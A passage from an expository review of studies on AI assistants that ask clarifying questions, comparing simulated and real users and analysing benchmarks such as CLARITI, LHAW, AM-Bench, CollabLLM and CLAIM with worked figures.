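The main simulator's pushback depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim, the simulator pushed back 16% of the time if a judging model considered the claim correct and 58% of the time if the judge considered it incorrect. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time, respectively. The simulator sometimes disputed a claim that its own character had made. Huang suggests that it behaves like an expert checking facts, although the experiment did not measure what the simulator or the users knew.

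The studies use different models and settings. Huang counted doubts and disagreement, while Zhou and colleagues counted frustration and accusations separately. A simulator could easily be both more polite than a real customer and more likely to correct a mistake.

### Which way the differences move success

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of Zhou and colleagues' tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperative, forthcoming simulators create an "easy mode". This is plausible, but they did not vary these behaviours one at a time, so the result doesn't show which of them made the tasks easier. One exception is UserLM-8B, which gave 4.8 identifiers per message, almost twice the human figure of 2.6, yet GPT-5.2 did worse with it than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialised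 simulators being poor at following complex instructions.

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, examine early disclosure more closely, but without human participants. They kept GPT-5.5 as the assistant on 375 customer-service tasks and changed only the simulator. The seven simulators were told to wait for the assistant to ask before giving information, and their most common failure was giving it too soon. One opened a conversation with its name and phone number before the assistant had asked for either.

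When a simulator disclosed information early, the assistant's success rate was 4.3 percentage points lower on average, compared with 51.5 points lower when a simulator strayed from its goal. The direction of the early-disclosure effect varied between simulators and types of task, so early disclosure does not clearly inflate success. But in successful conversations with early disclosure, the assistant asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls, so it got the same score for gathering less information itself.

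Seshadri and colleagues found that the effect of replacing people with simulators also depended on the task. They chose 18 retail tasks based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, with three tasks at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's average success rate on these tasks was 50% with simulators and 45.2% with American participants. But with the participants, it succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and on only 39.0% of attempts at the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator.

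Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. If every simulated attempt at a task failed, people could only do as well or better. The drop from 60% to 39.0% does not have that problem, although it is based on only three tasks.

The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, matched for difficulty. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user and 24.5% to the assistant, compared with 40.0% to the user and 48.9% to the assistant for simulators. They said people's errors came from ambiguity, misunderstandings and only partly following the instructions.

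The assistant completed 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's results also matched those of the Black speakers less closely, with an average calibration gap of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the White speakers.

### What an assistant might learn

None of these studies trained an assistant, so any implications for training are inferences. If a simulated user behaved as Zhou and colleagues describe, an assistant trained with it could learn to act as if every question will get a true, complete and patient answer.

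An assistant trained to expect true answers could trust users too much. In the earlier example of a crash on empty input, a question was worth 0.4 when the assistant was 60% sure of the right repair and the answer was always truthful. Suppose instead that one answer in five names the wrong repair, perhaps because the developer misread the question. An assistant that followed the answer would choose correctly 80% of the time, so the question would be worth only 0.2. If the assistant had started out 95% sure, following the answer would reduce its chance of being right to 80%. It would do better to check a surprising answer than to accept it, but it would never learn to do so by training with a simulator that is always right.

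If simulated users give complete answers, broad questions could look more useful than they are, as they did in the preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. A real customer might answer such a question in three words, and the assistant would then have to ask something more precise.

Patient simulated users could teach an assistant to ask too many questions, because a user who never gets annoyed and rates nearly every conversation highly does little to discourage needless ones. Simulated users who volunteer details early might have the opposite effect, because an assistant that usually receives names, numbers and preferences before it needs them can succeed without learning to ask for them. It may then ask too few questions when a real user leaves those details out. It is therefore hard to predict from a simulator's behaviour alone whether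 training will produce too many questions or too few.

Huang's results also suggest that if the simulated user reliably corrects errors, an assistant might learn to state a guess and wait for an objection instead of asking. With real users, silence would be weaker evidence that the guess was right. But Huang studied reactions to opinions and factual claims, and people may be quicker to object to a mistake about their own order.

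These inferences apply only to simulators that behave as described. Some simulators also give false answers. In one of Jain and Sandhu's conversations, the simulator claimed to be turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did. An assistant trained with that simulator would have a reason to check what the user told it, though it would be learning from invented events rather than ordinary human confusion. Experiments such as Suh and colleagues' are needed to show whether such differences harm training.

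### People playing a part

Most of the people in these comparisons were also acting out assigned roles. The participants in τ-bench had a sheet telling them what they wanted, which alternatives they would accept and often who they were. As in Chang and colleagues' experiment, they could answer many questions by checking the sheet. Seshadri and colleagues told them not to invent anything beyond the instructions, though they could say they were unsure. The comparison with simulators is fair because both have the same information, but we can learn little from it about people who have not decided what they want.

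The participants also had less at stake than real customers. Someone who won't miss a flight may give up sooner, or be more patient with a slow assistant. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant followed the role and made a reasonable effort. This was a sensible way to remove careless work, but it may also have removed some of the confusion and impatience that distinguish people from simulators. Huang's study avoids this problem because WildChat's users were pursuing their own purposes.

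People with something real in mind can produce results close to a simulator's. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (a mathematical model of making decisions with incomplete information), Dai, He and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that try to work out which of 15 similar products a shopper wants. In one test, people replaced the simulated shopper and described purchases they had already made. Together, the three assistants ranked the correct product first 40.9% of the time with people and 42.0% with the simulator. Conversations averaged 13.2 turns with people and 12.5 with the simulator.

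This simulator starts with a general wish and becomes more specific during the conversation. Dai and colleagues found that changing how it does this materially affected the results. The agreement between simulated users and people is good evidence for this particular design when shoppers know what they want. It isn't good evidence for vaguer wishes, because people who had already bought the product could not recreate not knowing what to buy.

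Wang and colleagues' participants came somewhat closer to that state. They used their own tastes and habits instead of an invented character's, and could reject a task that didn't fit their lives. They asked more specific questions than the simulators in three of the four kinds of planning, but less specific ones when planning to learn a new skill. Wang and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to ask precise questions about something they had not yet learned. Beginners may also struggle to answer an assistant's questions, such as which programming framework they prefer, while a simulated beginner can readily name one.

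## Held-out tests in which the gaps are still artificial

Researchers who train a model to ask clarifying questions usually test it on held-out tasks, which it did not see in training. They usually still create the gaps in these tasks by deleting information, and a simulated user still answers the questions. If the trained model does better on such a test, it has not simply memorised its training tasks. How much more we can conclude depends on what else changed between training and testing. The test of CLARITI, a question-asking model for software repair, differed more from training than most such tests do.

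### Making the tasks for CLARITI

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) started from natural vagueness. OpenAI's annotators had scored real software issues from 0 to 3 for how underspecified they were, and had explained their scores. The researchers took 112 issues that scored 2 or more and used the explanations to sort the missing information into six kinds:

- error information, such as an error message or a description of the wrong output
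- expected behaviour, or what the program should do instead
- implementation details, such as which function to change
- external references, such as another library's documentation
- steps to reproduce the problem
- software versions and other details of the computing environment

They then checked 50 further issues and found nothing that needed a seventh kind.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the first two are missing. In its table of categories, error information is missing from 65% of the issues and expected behaviour from 33%, but the text swaps the two figures. The latest version still has this discrepancy. An appendix reproduces the annotators' notes on five issues, of which four lacked expected behaviour and three lacked error information, but five issues are too few to show whether the table or the text is correct.

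The discrepancy matters because the researchers argue that the information people most often leave out differs from the information coding agents most need. They found error information to be the most useful. If the table is right, people also omit error information most often, and much of the argument no longer holds. The version in the text fits better with Kim and colleagues' finding that developers seldom tell a coding agent what behaviour they want.

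The kinds of gap came from real issues, but the researchers did not use these percentages to choose what to delete. For each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 listed which of the six kinds of information were present. The researchers picked up to three of them at random, and GPT-5 rewrote the issue without them. Version details, which were missing from only 3% of the vague issues, could therefore be deleted as easily as expected behaviour.

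One of the rewritten issues concerns Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The original writer wanted the library to stop converting certain table columns automatically, and had a plan to warn users first and then change the behaviour in version 5.2. GPT-5 removed the version details, the links and the expected behaviour. The new text calls Astropy's tables "the tabular container" and ends with three open questions, including whether the change would cause problems for users. It reads as if the writer were undecided, but the simulated user still has the original writer's plan and can give definite answers that an undecided person could not.

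The training tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection of issues from different software projects. DeepSeek-V3 deleted details from the issues and turned those details into example questions. The researchers removed any question that mentioned something found only in the complete issue, since a model that saw the shortened version could not have known to ask it. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small model with downloadable weights. They used 3,000 examples for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate the examples, and another 1,000 issues for reinforcement learning.

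### Four rewards

After supervised training, the model often asked about things the issue already stated, or used the same stock questions for every issue. The reinforcement learning therefore scored each set of questions in four ways:

non-redundancy = 1 − (redundant questions / all questions)

diversity = 1 − (similar questions / all questions)

answerability = answerable questions / all questions

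relevance = (1/N) × Σ w(category of question i)

A question is redundant if the shortened issue already answers it. A question is similar if it resembles another in the set or one the model recently asked about a different issue. A question is answerable if the complete issue contains the answer. In the last formula, N is the number of questions and w is a weight for the kind of information each question requests. The final reward is the average of the four scores.

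A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two measures gets no points for the later ones. Without this rule, the model could earn points for answerability by asking about facts already in the shortened issue, since the complete issue also contains them.

To set the weights, Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a coding agent on 700 shortened issues and fitted statistical models to predict success from the kinds of information each issue contained. They then calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the factors behind it. Error information had the largest average value, at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour had an average value of 0.057. The margins of error overlapped, so the researchers treat this order only as a tendency.

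The paper lists two sets of weights. Those in the main text add up to 1, and the largest is 0.340. Those in the appendix are 1.0 for error information, 0.6 for implementation details, 0.59 for version details, 0.58 for expected behaviour, 0.42 for reproduction steps and 0.23 for external references. The reported relevance scores are around 0.6, which is too high for an average of the first set, so the researchers probably used the second.

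One test issue described unwanted spaces in PDF files made with the documentation tool Sphinx. CLARITI generated requests for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a reproducible example and the software versions. A judging model classified these as questions about error information, reproduction steps and versions, and labelled all three answerable. If none was too similar to earlier questions, the reward would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.92, where 0.67 is the average of the weights 1.0, 0.42 and 0.59.

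The researchers based this reward on the four scores rather than on whether the software was repaired, because running a coding agent for every set of questions would have taken too much computing. This makes the final test more informative, since it measures repairs, which CLARITI's training did not measure.

### How well CLARITI did

The test used 250 of the shortened SWE-bench Verified issues. The question-asking model read each issue and asked all its questions at once. GPT-5, playing the user, answered from the complete issue. A coding agent running Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, then tried to resolve the issue.

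| Who asked the questions | Issues repaired | Questions judged answerable | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – | – |
| CLARITI after supervised training only | 24.2% | 38.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 34.1% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 33.9% | 5.2 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 39.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 36.9% | 5.1 |
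| CLARITI | 36.8% | 37.3% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the complete issue | 41.6% | – | – |

Deletion lowered the agent's success rate by 19.2 percentage points, and CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of them, or three quarters. CLARITI resolved three more of the 250 issues than GPT-5 did, a difference that could easily be chance. Its real advantage is that it asked fewer questions, gaining 4.8 points per question compared with 2.6 for GPT-5. If a correct repair has a value of 1, as in the earlier examples, CLARITI's questions were worth asking only if the user's effort in answering each one counts for less than 0.048. The limit for GPT-5's questions is 0.026.

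Supervised training alone helped very little, even though its examples were also made by deleting details. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and almost all of it disappeared when the researchers removed the answerability reward. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm performance by giving the agent useless material to read.

The other results do not fit this explanation well. GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable than those of the version trained without the answerability reward, yet they raised the repair rate to 29.6%. The model that received only supervised training asked a larger share of answerable questions than the finished CLARITI, but barely raised the repair rate. The content of the answers must have mattered as well as their number. Chance may also have played a part, because a repair rate measured on 250 issues can easily be off by several percentage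 points.

Seed OSS was also a fairly weak agent, since it failed on most issues even with complete information. *Ask or Assume* (2026) used a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on another underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified. A standard single agent resolved 61.2% of the issues, and a system with a separate agent for detecting missing information resolved 69.4%. This suggests that recognising gaps remains useful when the agent fixing the code is better, but it is not evidence of transfer, because the system was not trained to ask questions.

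### Which questions a real reporter could answer

In the CLARITI test, the judge counted only about 37% of questions as answerable, even for the best systems. CLARITI got roughly one useful answer per issue and GPT-5 about two. The judge had only the original issue to go by, so real users might have been able to answer more of the questions.

Real bug reporters often know more than they wrote in the issue, or can easily find out more. On the Sphinx issue, GPT-5 nano asked whether the unwanted spaces also appeared in the HTML version. The judge marked this as unanswerable because the original issue did not cover it, but the reporter could have looked. On an issue about Matplotlib, a plotting library, GPT-5 nano asked whether the bug also occurred with other display systems, and the judge marked that as unanswerable too. CLARITI asked nothing about the Matplotlib issue. Vijayvargiya and colleagues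 interpret this as sensible restraint, but CLARITI might have asked too little if the reporter was willing to change a setting and try again.

Annotators had screened SWE-bench Verified for clarity, so its simulated users know what the writers of good reports knew, which is more than other reporters know. The researchers' examples of answerable questions include requests for a stack trace and for a ten-line script that demonstrates the problem. Reporters in Zimmermann and colleagues' survey found these kinds of information hard to provide.

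Training and the test used the same definition of answerability. CLARITI learned to ask for what complete reports contain, and the test gave it credit for doing so. The six relevance weights also came from shortened versions of the same 500 issues that supplied the test, and from the same coding agent. Six weights contain little information about any one issue, but they do adapt the reward to this benchmark and this agent.

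CLARITI devoted 26.4% of its questions to error information, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5, and 16.7% to expected behaviour, compared with 21.5% for GPT-5. This mix suits issues from which a model has deleted the error messages. It could be a disadvantage with developers' own requests to coding agents, which may call for fewer questions about errors and more about expected behaviour.

### Checking that a deletion matters

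A shortened request may look realistic even if an agent could complete it without asking a question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues read 50 of their rewrites to check that the intended details were gone and the text was plausible. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, went further and had agents attempt the shortened tasks.

They began with tasks that agents could complete, or at least get well into, when they had full instructions. These came from three benchmarks, which cover office work, the use of online tools and software repair. For each task, Gemini 3 Flash picked out pieces of information that could be removed. It rated how much damage the removal would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the information (guessability), giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The two ratings gave each piece a priority:

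priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of a file that the agent must create has a guessability of 0, because only the user can supply it. The name of an existing file might get 0.5, because the agent could find it by listing the folder. If the wrong name would ruin the task in either case, the new file's name has a priority of 1 and the existing file's name has a priority of 0.5.

Gemini then rewrote the task without one or two of these pieces, and agents attempted it several times without being able to ask questions. Pu and colleagues sorted the shortened tasks by what happened:

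- A task is outcome-critical if every attempt fails.
- It is divergent if some attempts succeed but the results vary.
- It is benign if the agents reliably succeed anyway.
- It is a new task if the attempts all fail by the original standard but reach the same result, and a judging model finds that this result satisfies the shortened request.

The last group includes deletions that leave a different but complete request. If the original request asks for all users aged 18 to 34 and the deletion removes the ages, the agent can list all users. It would have no reason to ask anything, but it would fail the original test.

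Of 233 deletions from the office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 created new tasks. The last two groups, about one deletion in seven, left nothing that the agents needed to ask about. If such cases go unnoticed, training can reward the model for needless questions or penalize it for doing what the request says. Pu and colleagues discarded the new tasks but deliberately kept some benign ones, which can reveal whether a model asks too many questions.

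Asking helped much more on the tasks sorted as outcome-critical than on those sorted as benign. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 14% of the outcome-critical tool-use tasks at least once in three attempts without a simulated user, and 70% with one. By the same measure, it completed 90% of the benign tasks without asking questions. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on the benign tasks when it could ask, falling from 95% to 85%, although there were only 20 of them.

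This check is less informative for four of the 13 office tasks. No reference model had fully completed any of the four even with the original instructions, so repeated failure on the shortened versions is weak evidence that the deletion caused it. The results also depend on the agents' abilities, since a better agent might find information that these ones missed.

The check also doesn't ensure that a person could have written the request. One spreadsheet task originally asked for the contents of each cell to be centred horizontally, but after the deletion it read, "Make sure all cell values are in their cells". A model could learn to ask questions when a sentence is damaged in this way, which would be little help with a fluent request that leaves out a decision. Pu and colleagues also told the agents that critical information might be missing, so the agents did not have to recognise that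 possibility themselves.

The agents asked fewer questions when told the user was busy. In 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user who was waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. The benefit from asking also fell, from 25.6 to 16.7 points on a measure of partial completion. Instructions seldom describe a real user's patience, so an assistant would have to judge it from the conversation.

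### Missing information and ambiguous information

*AM-Bench* compares requests that leave out a detail with requests that state it ambiguously. It has 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol helped draft the incomplete versions, and the researchers reviewed them. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the task as originally intended and respects all the original constraints, including any it was not told about.

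In one complete task, the agent must count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the instruction is "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with a missing goal gives the file's location and some restrictions, but no task.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

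C is 1 if the agent asked a question in that run and 0 if not. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the same agent's average success on the complete version of the task. A run with a question is scored as F, as if the agent had achieved its usual result with full information. This assumption is generous, because a real answer may be incomplete and the agent may already have broken a rule before asking.

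| What was incomplete | Ambiguous: observed success | Ambiguous: estimated with answers | Missing: observed success | Missing: estimated with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 31.6% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 34.4% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

With complete instructions, the success rate was 76.5%. A missing goal did more harm than an ambiguous one, but answers to the agents' questions would have undone more of that harm, presumably because an agent can choose an interpretation of an ambiguous goal and carry on, but has little to act on without a goal. Agents did not always ask even when the goal was missing. In one combination of model and software, 112 of 141 such runs ended with the task incomplete but no rule broken, and only 55 of those 112 included a question.

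Almost every request that Kim and colleagues collected stated a problem or a feature, so the versions with ambiguous goals are probably closer to ordinary use than those with missing goals. The estimated gain from the agents' questions was only 6.6 points when goals were ambiguous, compared with 24.1 points when they were missing. A test that relies on conspicuous gaps could make a model look better at asking questions than it would seem to its users.

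Missing constraints are harder still, because nothing in the request may hint at them. An agent that schedules a meeting has no reason to ask whether a file is off limits if nobody has mentioned a restriction. But the 0% success rate exaggerates the effect of leaving a rule out, because of how the researchers constructed these tasks. In the scheduling example, they removed the ban on using certain protected material and also told the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful", which encouraged the agent to break the rule they had removed.

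Pu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for vague wording. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19.2% of the office tasks when they replaced details with vague phrases, and on 29.6% when they deleted the details. They suggest that an agent may confidently misinterpret a phrase such as "the file" but notice when the information is absent. The studies may disagree because they define missing information differently. Pu and colleagues removed one or two details, while *AM-Bench* sometimes removes the whole purpose of the request. Two training sets with "missing information" could therefore give a model quite different practice.

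*AM-Bench* also shows that how often an agent asks questions depends on the harness as well as the model. A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. The study ran five models in four harnesses. On the incomplete tasks, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the others. A model that learns when to ask in one harness may therefore behave differently in another, even if the users and requests stay the same.

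### What remains the same in a held-out test

CLARITI's results are good evidence for a limited kind of transfer. DeepSeek-V3 made the deletions in the model's training data, but the model also asked useful questions about issues that GPT-5 had shortened, from software projects absent from its training. If it had learned only the patterns in DeepSeek-V3's deletions, it should have gained much less from the issues GPT-5 shortened.

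But the two models that deleted information may have done so in similar ways. Both were given complete reports and instructions to remove information, and both may tend to keep the general purpose while dropping the details. A third model could easily do the same. Testing whether CLARITI depends on such a pattern would require requests that people had left incomplete themselves, like the issues in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' earlier comparison for Ambig-SWE.

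The answers changed even less than the requests. In the tests of CLARITI and LHAW, a simulated user replied immediately from a written record, and in *AM-Bench* nobody replied. These tests cannot show whether a person would understand the question, have the information or bother to look for it. Using a different simulator would vary the replies, but they would still not come from a person with a problem to solve.

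Every issue in the CLARITI test had something missing, which was also unrealistic. The test therefore could not measure how often CLARITI asks needless questions about complete issues. If it asked three questions about every issue, the questions achieved nothing on complete ones, and only a third of issues were incomplete, the average gain would fall from 14.4 points to 4.8. The questions would then be worth asking only if the burden of each on the user were less than 0.016, instead of 0.048.

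CLARITI asked no questions about the Matplotlib issue, which suggests that it would sometimes refrain from asking, but one example is not enough to estimate how often. LHAW's benign tasks would allow a better test of whether a model can tell when to ask. But Pu and colleagues chose the mix of tasks, with 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign tasks in the tool-use set, so estimating the proportions in real use requires data on requests that people actually make.

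## Tests on questions that were ambiguous as written

CLARITI and LHAW test models on complete requests from which a language model removed information. In other test sets, people wrote the questions and annotators marked the ones with more than one reasonable reading. If a model trained on artificial gaps also asks at the right moments on these questions, it has learned more than how to recognize one kind of deletion. Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test on CollabLLM, which they had trained on conversations about code.

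### Scoring a reply by what follows it

Most training scores each reply by itself, which puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage because they don't contain an answer. Wu and colleagues instead score a reply by how the rest of the conversation is likely to go:

MR(m | h, g) = E_f[ R(h, m, f | g) ]

Here h is the conversation so far, m is the assistant's reply, g is the simulated user's goal and f is one way the conversation could continue. R is a score for the whole conversation, and E_f averages it over possible continuations. To estimate this average, GPT-4o mini plays the user and carries the conversation forward by up to two turns, three times for each reply. The score has three parts:

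R = success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

In the coding tasks, success depends on whether the final code passes its tests. The middle term penalizes long conversations. With λ at 0.0005, it subtracts half a point for every 1,000 tokens, up to one point. A judging model rates interactivity from 0 to 1, and Wu and colleagues' published instructions for such ratings give the top mark only to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. A question can therefore earn credit even if it doesn't improve the code. The length penalty does little to prevent this, since it subtracts only 0.015 points for a 30-token question.

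In one example, the simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, assumed the text should be in lower case and without common words such as "the", and its code was wrong. CollabLLM first asked which method of splitting the user preferred and how to handle errors, and its final code passed every test. Both first replies would have scored zero under a reward for immediate success, but the question scored much higher under a reward that looked two turns ahead.

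Training raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 9.3% to 13.0% on new coding conversations with the simulator. Instructing the base model to ask questions, without training it, raised the share to 11.0%.

### From coding to questions about a passage

Wu and colleagues then tested the coding-trained model, without further training, on questions from Abg-CoQA, a collection of conversations about short passages of text. They recorded whether each reply was a clarifying question or a direct answer.

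| Measure | CollabLLM | Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked on ambiguous questions | 52.84% | 16.26% | 15.44% |
| Answered clear questions directly | 72.32% | 90.40% | 95.60% |
| Macro accuracy | 62.58% | 53.33% | 55.52% |
| Macro F1 | 55.08% | 53.31% | 56.62% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification on ambiguous questions more than three times as often as its base model, but it also did so on 27.68% of clear questions, compared with the base model's 9.60%. Wu and colleagues are generous in saying that it maintained high accuracy on clear questions, since that accuracy fell by 18 points.

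CollabLLM asked about 52.84% of the ambiguous requests and 27.68% of the clear ones. If the base model had added questions at random until it matched CollabLLM's rate on clear requests, it would have asked about roughly 33% of the ambiguous ones. CollabLLM's rate is well above that, so some of what it learned from code about when to ask carried over to reading.

The two summary scores rank the models differently. Macro accuracy is the average of the first two rows, so it treats ambiguous and clear questions as equally common. Macro F1 also reflects how many of a model's clarifying questions were needed, which depends on the share of test questions that are ambiguous. The published F1 scores are consistent with a test set in which about 12% of questions are ambiguous. In such a set, about four in five of CollabLLM's clarifying questions would be unnecessary, nearly the same proportion as for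 the base model, compared with about two in three for GPT-4o.

CollabLLM receives a standing instruction before each conversation (its system prompt) to always ask when a message is unclear. Such an instruction can make a model ask more often without any training, so the comparison with the base model isolates the effect of training only if both had the same prompt.

### How natural Abg-CoQA is

The questions come from CoQA, an earlier collection in which people ask a series of questions about a passage. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Abg-CoQA*, found that few of these questions were ambiguous. To find more, they showed annotators only the last one or two exchanges of each conversation and favoured questions that a model answered correctly with the full conversation but got wrong with the shortened one.

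One passage describes Meryl Streep's role in *Out of Africa*. The conversation establishes that her character is a Danish woman, and the next question is "What did she do?" To clarify, the annotator asks whether "she" is the actress or the character. In about half of a sample of 50 ambiguous questions, a word such as "she" could refer to more than one thing. Others did not specify the time, the event or the type of answer wanted.

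Guo and colleagues kept the wording of the questions in Abg-CoQA but removed earlier parts of the conversations. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from that cut, and the original question may have been clear in context. Abg-CoQA is more natural than a shortened bug report, because a person wrote the question and an annotator had to find the problem, but it isn't a sample of what people leave unclear when they can see the whole conversation.

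Even after this selection, annotators marked only 994 of 8,615 questions (11.5%) as ambiguous. In a trial with 50 questions from a different collection, the figure was 2%.

The labels are also uncertain. Two annotators independently judged 68 of the questions, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Another annotator might have approved some of the questions counted as CollabLLM's mistakes, but might also have rejected some counted as correct, so the uncertainty doesn't explain away its poor result. It does mean that small differences between models on this test mean little.

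### When asking more often pays off

The share of ambiguous requests decides whether CollabLLM improves on its base model. Wu and colleagues do not calculate this, but their figures make it possible:

accuracy = r × A + (1 − r) × C

CollabLLM asks a question on 52.84% of ambiguous requests and answers 72.32% of clear requests directly. The base model asks on 16.26% of ambiguous requests and answers 90.40% of clear ones directly. If 10% of requests are ambiguous, CollabLLM acts correctly, by asking when a request is ambiguous and answering when it is clear, on 0.1 × 52.84 + 0.9 × 72.32 = 70.4% of all requests. The base model does so on 0.1 × 16.26 + 0.9 × 90.40 = 83.0%.

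Training raised CollabLLM's score by 36.58 points on ambiguous requests and lowered it by 18.08 on clear ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, CollabLLM does better than the same model before training only when more than about 33% of requests are ambiguous (18.08 / (18.08 + 36.58)). To do better than GPT-4o, it needs that share to be above about 38%.

Wrong guesses and needless questions may not be equally harmful. If a wrong guess does three times as much harm, CollabLLM beats its base model once 14% of requests are ambiguous. A ratio of three might be too low for an assistant that deletes files or books flights. For one that answers trivia questions, a needless question could easily be the worse error. If it does twice as much harm as a wrong guess, CollabLLM breaks even with its base model when about 50% of requests are ambiguous.

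The calculation also assumes that the two rates would hold for other kinds of requests, which is doubtful. A clear coding request may look nothing like a clear question about a passage, so CollabLLM could ask needless questions about one much more often than the other.

### Training on searches that people typed

Models can instead be trained on natural ambiguity. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) used questions people had typed into Google. Several annotators had looked for the answer to each question and sometimes found different answers because they had understood it differently. A later dataset, AmbigQA, had added more interpretations and marked about 56% of the questions as ambiguous.

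The method treats each annotated answer as belonging to a different user. When the model asks a clarifying question, every simulated user replies according to the answer they want, and the model then answers each of them. The score for the clarifying question is the share of users who get the right answer:

score(q) = (1/k) × Σ EM(ŷ_i, y_i)

Here k is the number of users, y_i is the answer that user i wants and ŷ_i is the one that user i receives. EM is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a search mentions football, and one user means American football while another means soccer. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, for a score of 0.5, but asking which sport they mean can satisfy both, for a score of 1. If everyone wants the same answer, a correct direct reply also scores 1, and Zhang, Knox and Choi break ties in favour of answering. Unlike CollabLLM's interactivity score,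 this discourages needless questions.

The method improved F1, a measure of how well the model's answers covered the annotated ones, by 4 to 5% across three small models, compared with training that scored only the immediate reply. It also improved accuracy in deciding when to ask by 3%. These gains are modest, and the test questions came from the same source as the training questions. The study shows that a model can learn from naturally ambiguous questions, but not whether this works better than learning from artificially incomplete tasks, because nobody compared the two on the same test.

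Its users were also simulated. A real searcher knows what they mean but not the answer, whereas Zhang, Knox and Choi gave their simulated users the answer and had them work backwards to a reply. They discarded replies that contained the answer, but a simulated user could still confirm a detail that a real searcher could not know.

CollabLLM's trade-off would be a good one if 56% of real searches needed a clarifying question, but *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that figure. AmbigQA's annotators marked "Who took control of the Italian government in 1922?" as ambiguous because "Benito Mussolini" and "the Fascists" are both correct, but an assistant can give both answers in one sentence. The share of questions on which asking is better than answering is therefore lower than the share the annotators marked as ambiguous.

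### Synthetic training and outside tests

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on synthetic data and tested it on three collections that it had not trained on. They built about 10,000 training examples without human labels. Five language models answer the same query, and a program groups the answers by meaning. The spread of the answers gives an entropy:

E = −Σ p_i log p_i

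Here p_i is the share of answers in group i. If all five models agree, the entropy is 0. If four agree and one differs, it is 0.50 with natural logarithms. The threshold for asking is 0.45, so one differing answer is enough to flag a query. Another model judges whether the query lacks essential information, and a further model resolves any conflict between the two signals.

When a query needs clarification, a model writes three possible questions and a simulated user answers each one. The training example keeps the question whose answer most reduces disagreement among five models. This reduction is another imperfect proxy for the question's value, because an answer can lead the models to agree on something the user did not want.

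The table shows the share of queries on which each model correctly decided whether to ask. The first column of results is for the better of two untrained models of the same size. The last is for a version that learned from the five models' disagreement but not from the other judgments.

| Test set | Untrained 8B model | CLAIM | Trained on disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test (synthetic) | 61.35% | 81.85% | 74.60% |
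| IN3 | 82.86% | 87.04% | 79.63% |
| CLAMBER | 54.87% | 65.18% | 48.59% |

Yang and colleagues describe IN3 as grounded in vague instructions from real users and CLAMBER as a general collection covering many topics, but neither description establishes that people wrote every query. Still, CLAIM kept about half its advantage on CLAMBER, where it led by 10.3 points, compared with 20.5 on the openly synthetic test. The version trained on disagreement alone gained 13 points on the synthetic test but did worse on CLAMBER than either untrained model, so it would have looked successful if only the synthetic test had been run.

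IN3 is a weak test of whether a model asks at the right times, because nearly all of its requests are vague. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 108 requests, 95 of which need a question. If so, a model that always asked would be right 88.0% of the time, slightly more often than CLAIM. The same figures imply that CLAIM asked questions on roughly 6 of the 13 clear requests.

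Yang and colleagues also trained a version on IN3's own training data. It scored 89.81% on IN3, higher than CLAIM, but only 56.00% on CLAMBER, barely above the untrained models. In this case, training on data closer to real requests did not help the model generalize better, perhaps because the data covered a narrower range of tasks.

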